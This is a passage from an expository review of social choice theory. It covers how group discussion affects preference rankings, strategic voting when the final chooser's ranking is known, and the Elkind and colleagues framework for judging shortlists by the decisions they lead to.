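- If all the members start with the same ranking, they keep it.
- Each member's initial ranking sometimes affects their own final ranking.
- The members' final comparisons of two options depend only on their initial comparisons of those two.

The second and fourth conditions are enough to ensure that a dominated option stays dominated after discussion. By the second, if everyone starts with the same ranking, with d above c, everyone still prefers d to c at the end. By the fourth, the same must be true whenever everyone initially prefers d to c, whatever they think of the other options. If discussion really worked this way, excluding c early would do no harm.

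But discussion can reverse a unanimous preference even without new facts from outside. Suppose c has three merits, and each of three members knows a different one. All three know both merits of d, so each counts two merits for d and one for c, and ranks d higher. When they talk, they find that c has three merits and d has two. This breaks the model's assumptions, because the outcome depends on what the members know as well as how they rank the options.

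List also reviews a 2015 model by Juan Perote-Peña and Ashley Piggins, in which some rankings are objectively correct. A member who is right about a pair of options never abandons that view and can persuade others whose rankings are similar enough. If people are open enough to persuasion, a carefully designed sequence of conversations followed by a suitable vote can always lead to the correct result. But the model assumes that every possible ranking has at least one supporter at the start. Every option is then somebody's favourite and none is dominated, so the model doesn't cover cases like c.

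### Conflicts that discussion leaves in place

Even if discussion always removed majority cycles, other conflicts would remain. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every profile, so it still holds after a discussion. Discussion makes some of the troublesome profiles less likely but doesn't rule them out. Even after the most successful of the 13 discussions, about a fifth of the participants had rankings that didn't fit the common line.

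Some conflicts can arise with only two options, which always fit on a line. Suppose three panels of five members each discuss whether to choose x or y. Two panels prefer x by 3–2, and the third prefers y by 5–0. Most panels prefer x, but most members prefer y, by 9–6. Further discussion within each panel doesn't settle which count the group should use.

Discussion can also make strategic ranking easier. In the earlier example with five voters, voter 5 gains under plurality rule by putting c above her favourite, b, because this breaks a tie between a and c. She may not know about the tie before the discussion, but she probably will afterwards.

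Defenders of deliberation reply that people who have to justify their preferences in public will lose the others' trust if they lie. This argument is most convincing when members explain their views and vote openly, and expect to work together again. It is weaker when the ballot is secret or the false ranking is easy to defend. For example, voter 5 only has to say that the discussion persuaded her that c is better than b.

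### The person who chooses next

The theorems about strategic ranking mostly assume that voters don't know how the final choice will be made, but members of real committees often do. Barberà and Coelho point out that a voter who ranks three options (a, b, c) may prefer the list {a, c} to {a, b}. If she knows that the official making the final choice ranks them (b, a, c), she expects {a, b} to lead to b and {a, c} to lead to a.

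Now suppose that all the members have the ranking (a, b, c) and must propose exactly two names. The list {a, c} fails even pairwise Pareto optimality, because everyone ranks c below the unlisted b. But every member prefers this list, because the official has no attractive alternative to a and so chooses everyone's favourite.

Padding the list this way is risky if the members aren't sure of the official's ranking. Suppose they value a, b and c at 10, 6 and 0, and think the official is equally likely to prefer a or b. Then {a, b} is worth 8 to them. The padded list {a, c} is better only if the chance that the official would appoint c from it is below 20%.

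When voters know the official's ranking, they can also gain by lying under rules that otherwise resist strategic ranking. Suppose two voters have the rankings (a, b, c) and (c, b, a), and the official's ranking is again (b, a, c). The Pareto rule lists all three options, and the official picks b. If voter 1 submits (a, c, b) instead, both voters appear to prefer c to b, so b drops off the list and the official picks a. Voter 1 has gained by lying, although the Pareto rule is strategyproof under Fishburn's comparison. The lie isn't an improvement under that comparison because an official with the ranking (b, c, a) would pick c instead of b, which is worse for voter 1.

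No list rule can fully avoid this problem. If the official's ranking is fixed and known, the list rule and the official's choice together form a voting rule with a single winner. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, unless one voter is a dictator or fewer than three options can ever win.

### When others draw up the list

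Under the rule of k names, a group makes the list and an individual chooses from it, but in many public votes a few people make the list and a large group chooses. Elkind and colleagues propose a general framework for this second case. A sample of the voters, outside experts or even AI systems may draw up the list, usually with only partial information about what the voters want.

Elkind and colleagues suggest judging the list by the decision it leads to. In their terms, a shortlisting procedure "recovers" a property if the voters' final decision has that property given their preferences over all the options, including those left off the list. For efficiency, this means that no excluded option is better for every voter than the one they chose.

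A sample of the voters can guarantee an efficient final choice. If all the voters prefer y to x, so does everyone in the sample. Any list that is efficient for the sample is therefore efficient for the whole electorate, and so is any option chosen from it. But the sample may leave out too much. If a tenth of the voters prefer x to y and the rest prefer y, five randomly chosen voters will unanimously prefer y about 59% of the time and exclude x as dominated when it isn't. Outside experts can't guarantee an efficient list or final choice, because all of them may prefer an option that every voter ranks below another.

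A list can also represent the voters well and still lead to a bad decision. In an example by Elkind and colleagues, four voters each have a different favourite among projects A, B, C and D, and all of them rank E second. The ballot has room for four projects, and the city will fund two. Listing A, B, C and D includes every voter's favourite, but whichever two the city funds, two voters get neither their first nor their second choice. These two voters are half the electorate, so they could reasonably claim one of the two funded projects, and both prefer E to either project the city funded.

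In this example nothing is dominated, so efficiency doesn't help the organisers choose between the lists. They need to know that the city will fund two projects, and that E is a good compromise for whichever voters miss out.

Elkind and colleagues also argue that the shortlist matters for more than the final decision. Suppose half of the voters approve of a project that would narrowly lose to another. Leaving it off the ballot wouldn't change the result, but its supporters may feel manipulated and stay away from the next vote.
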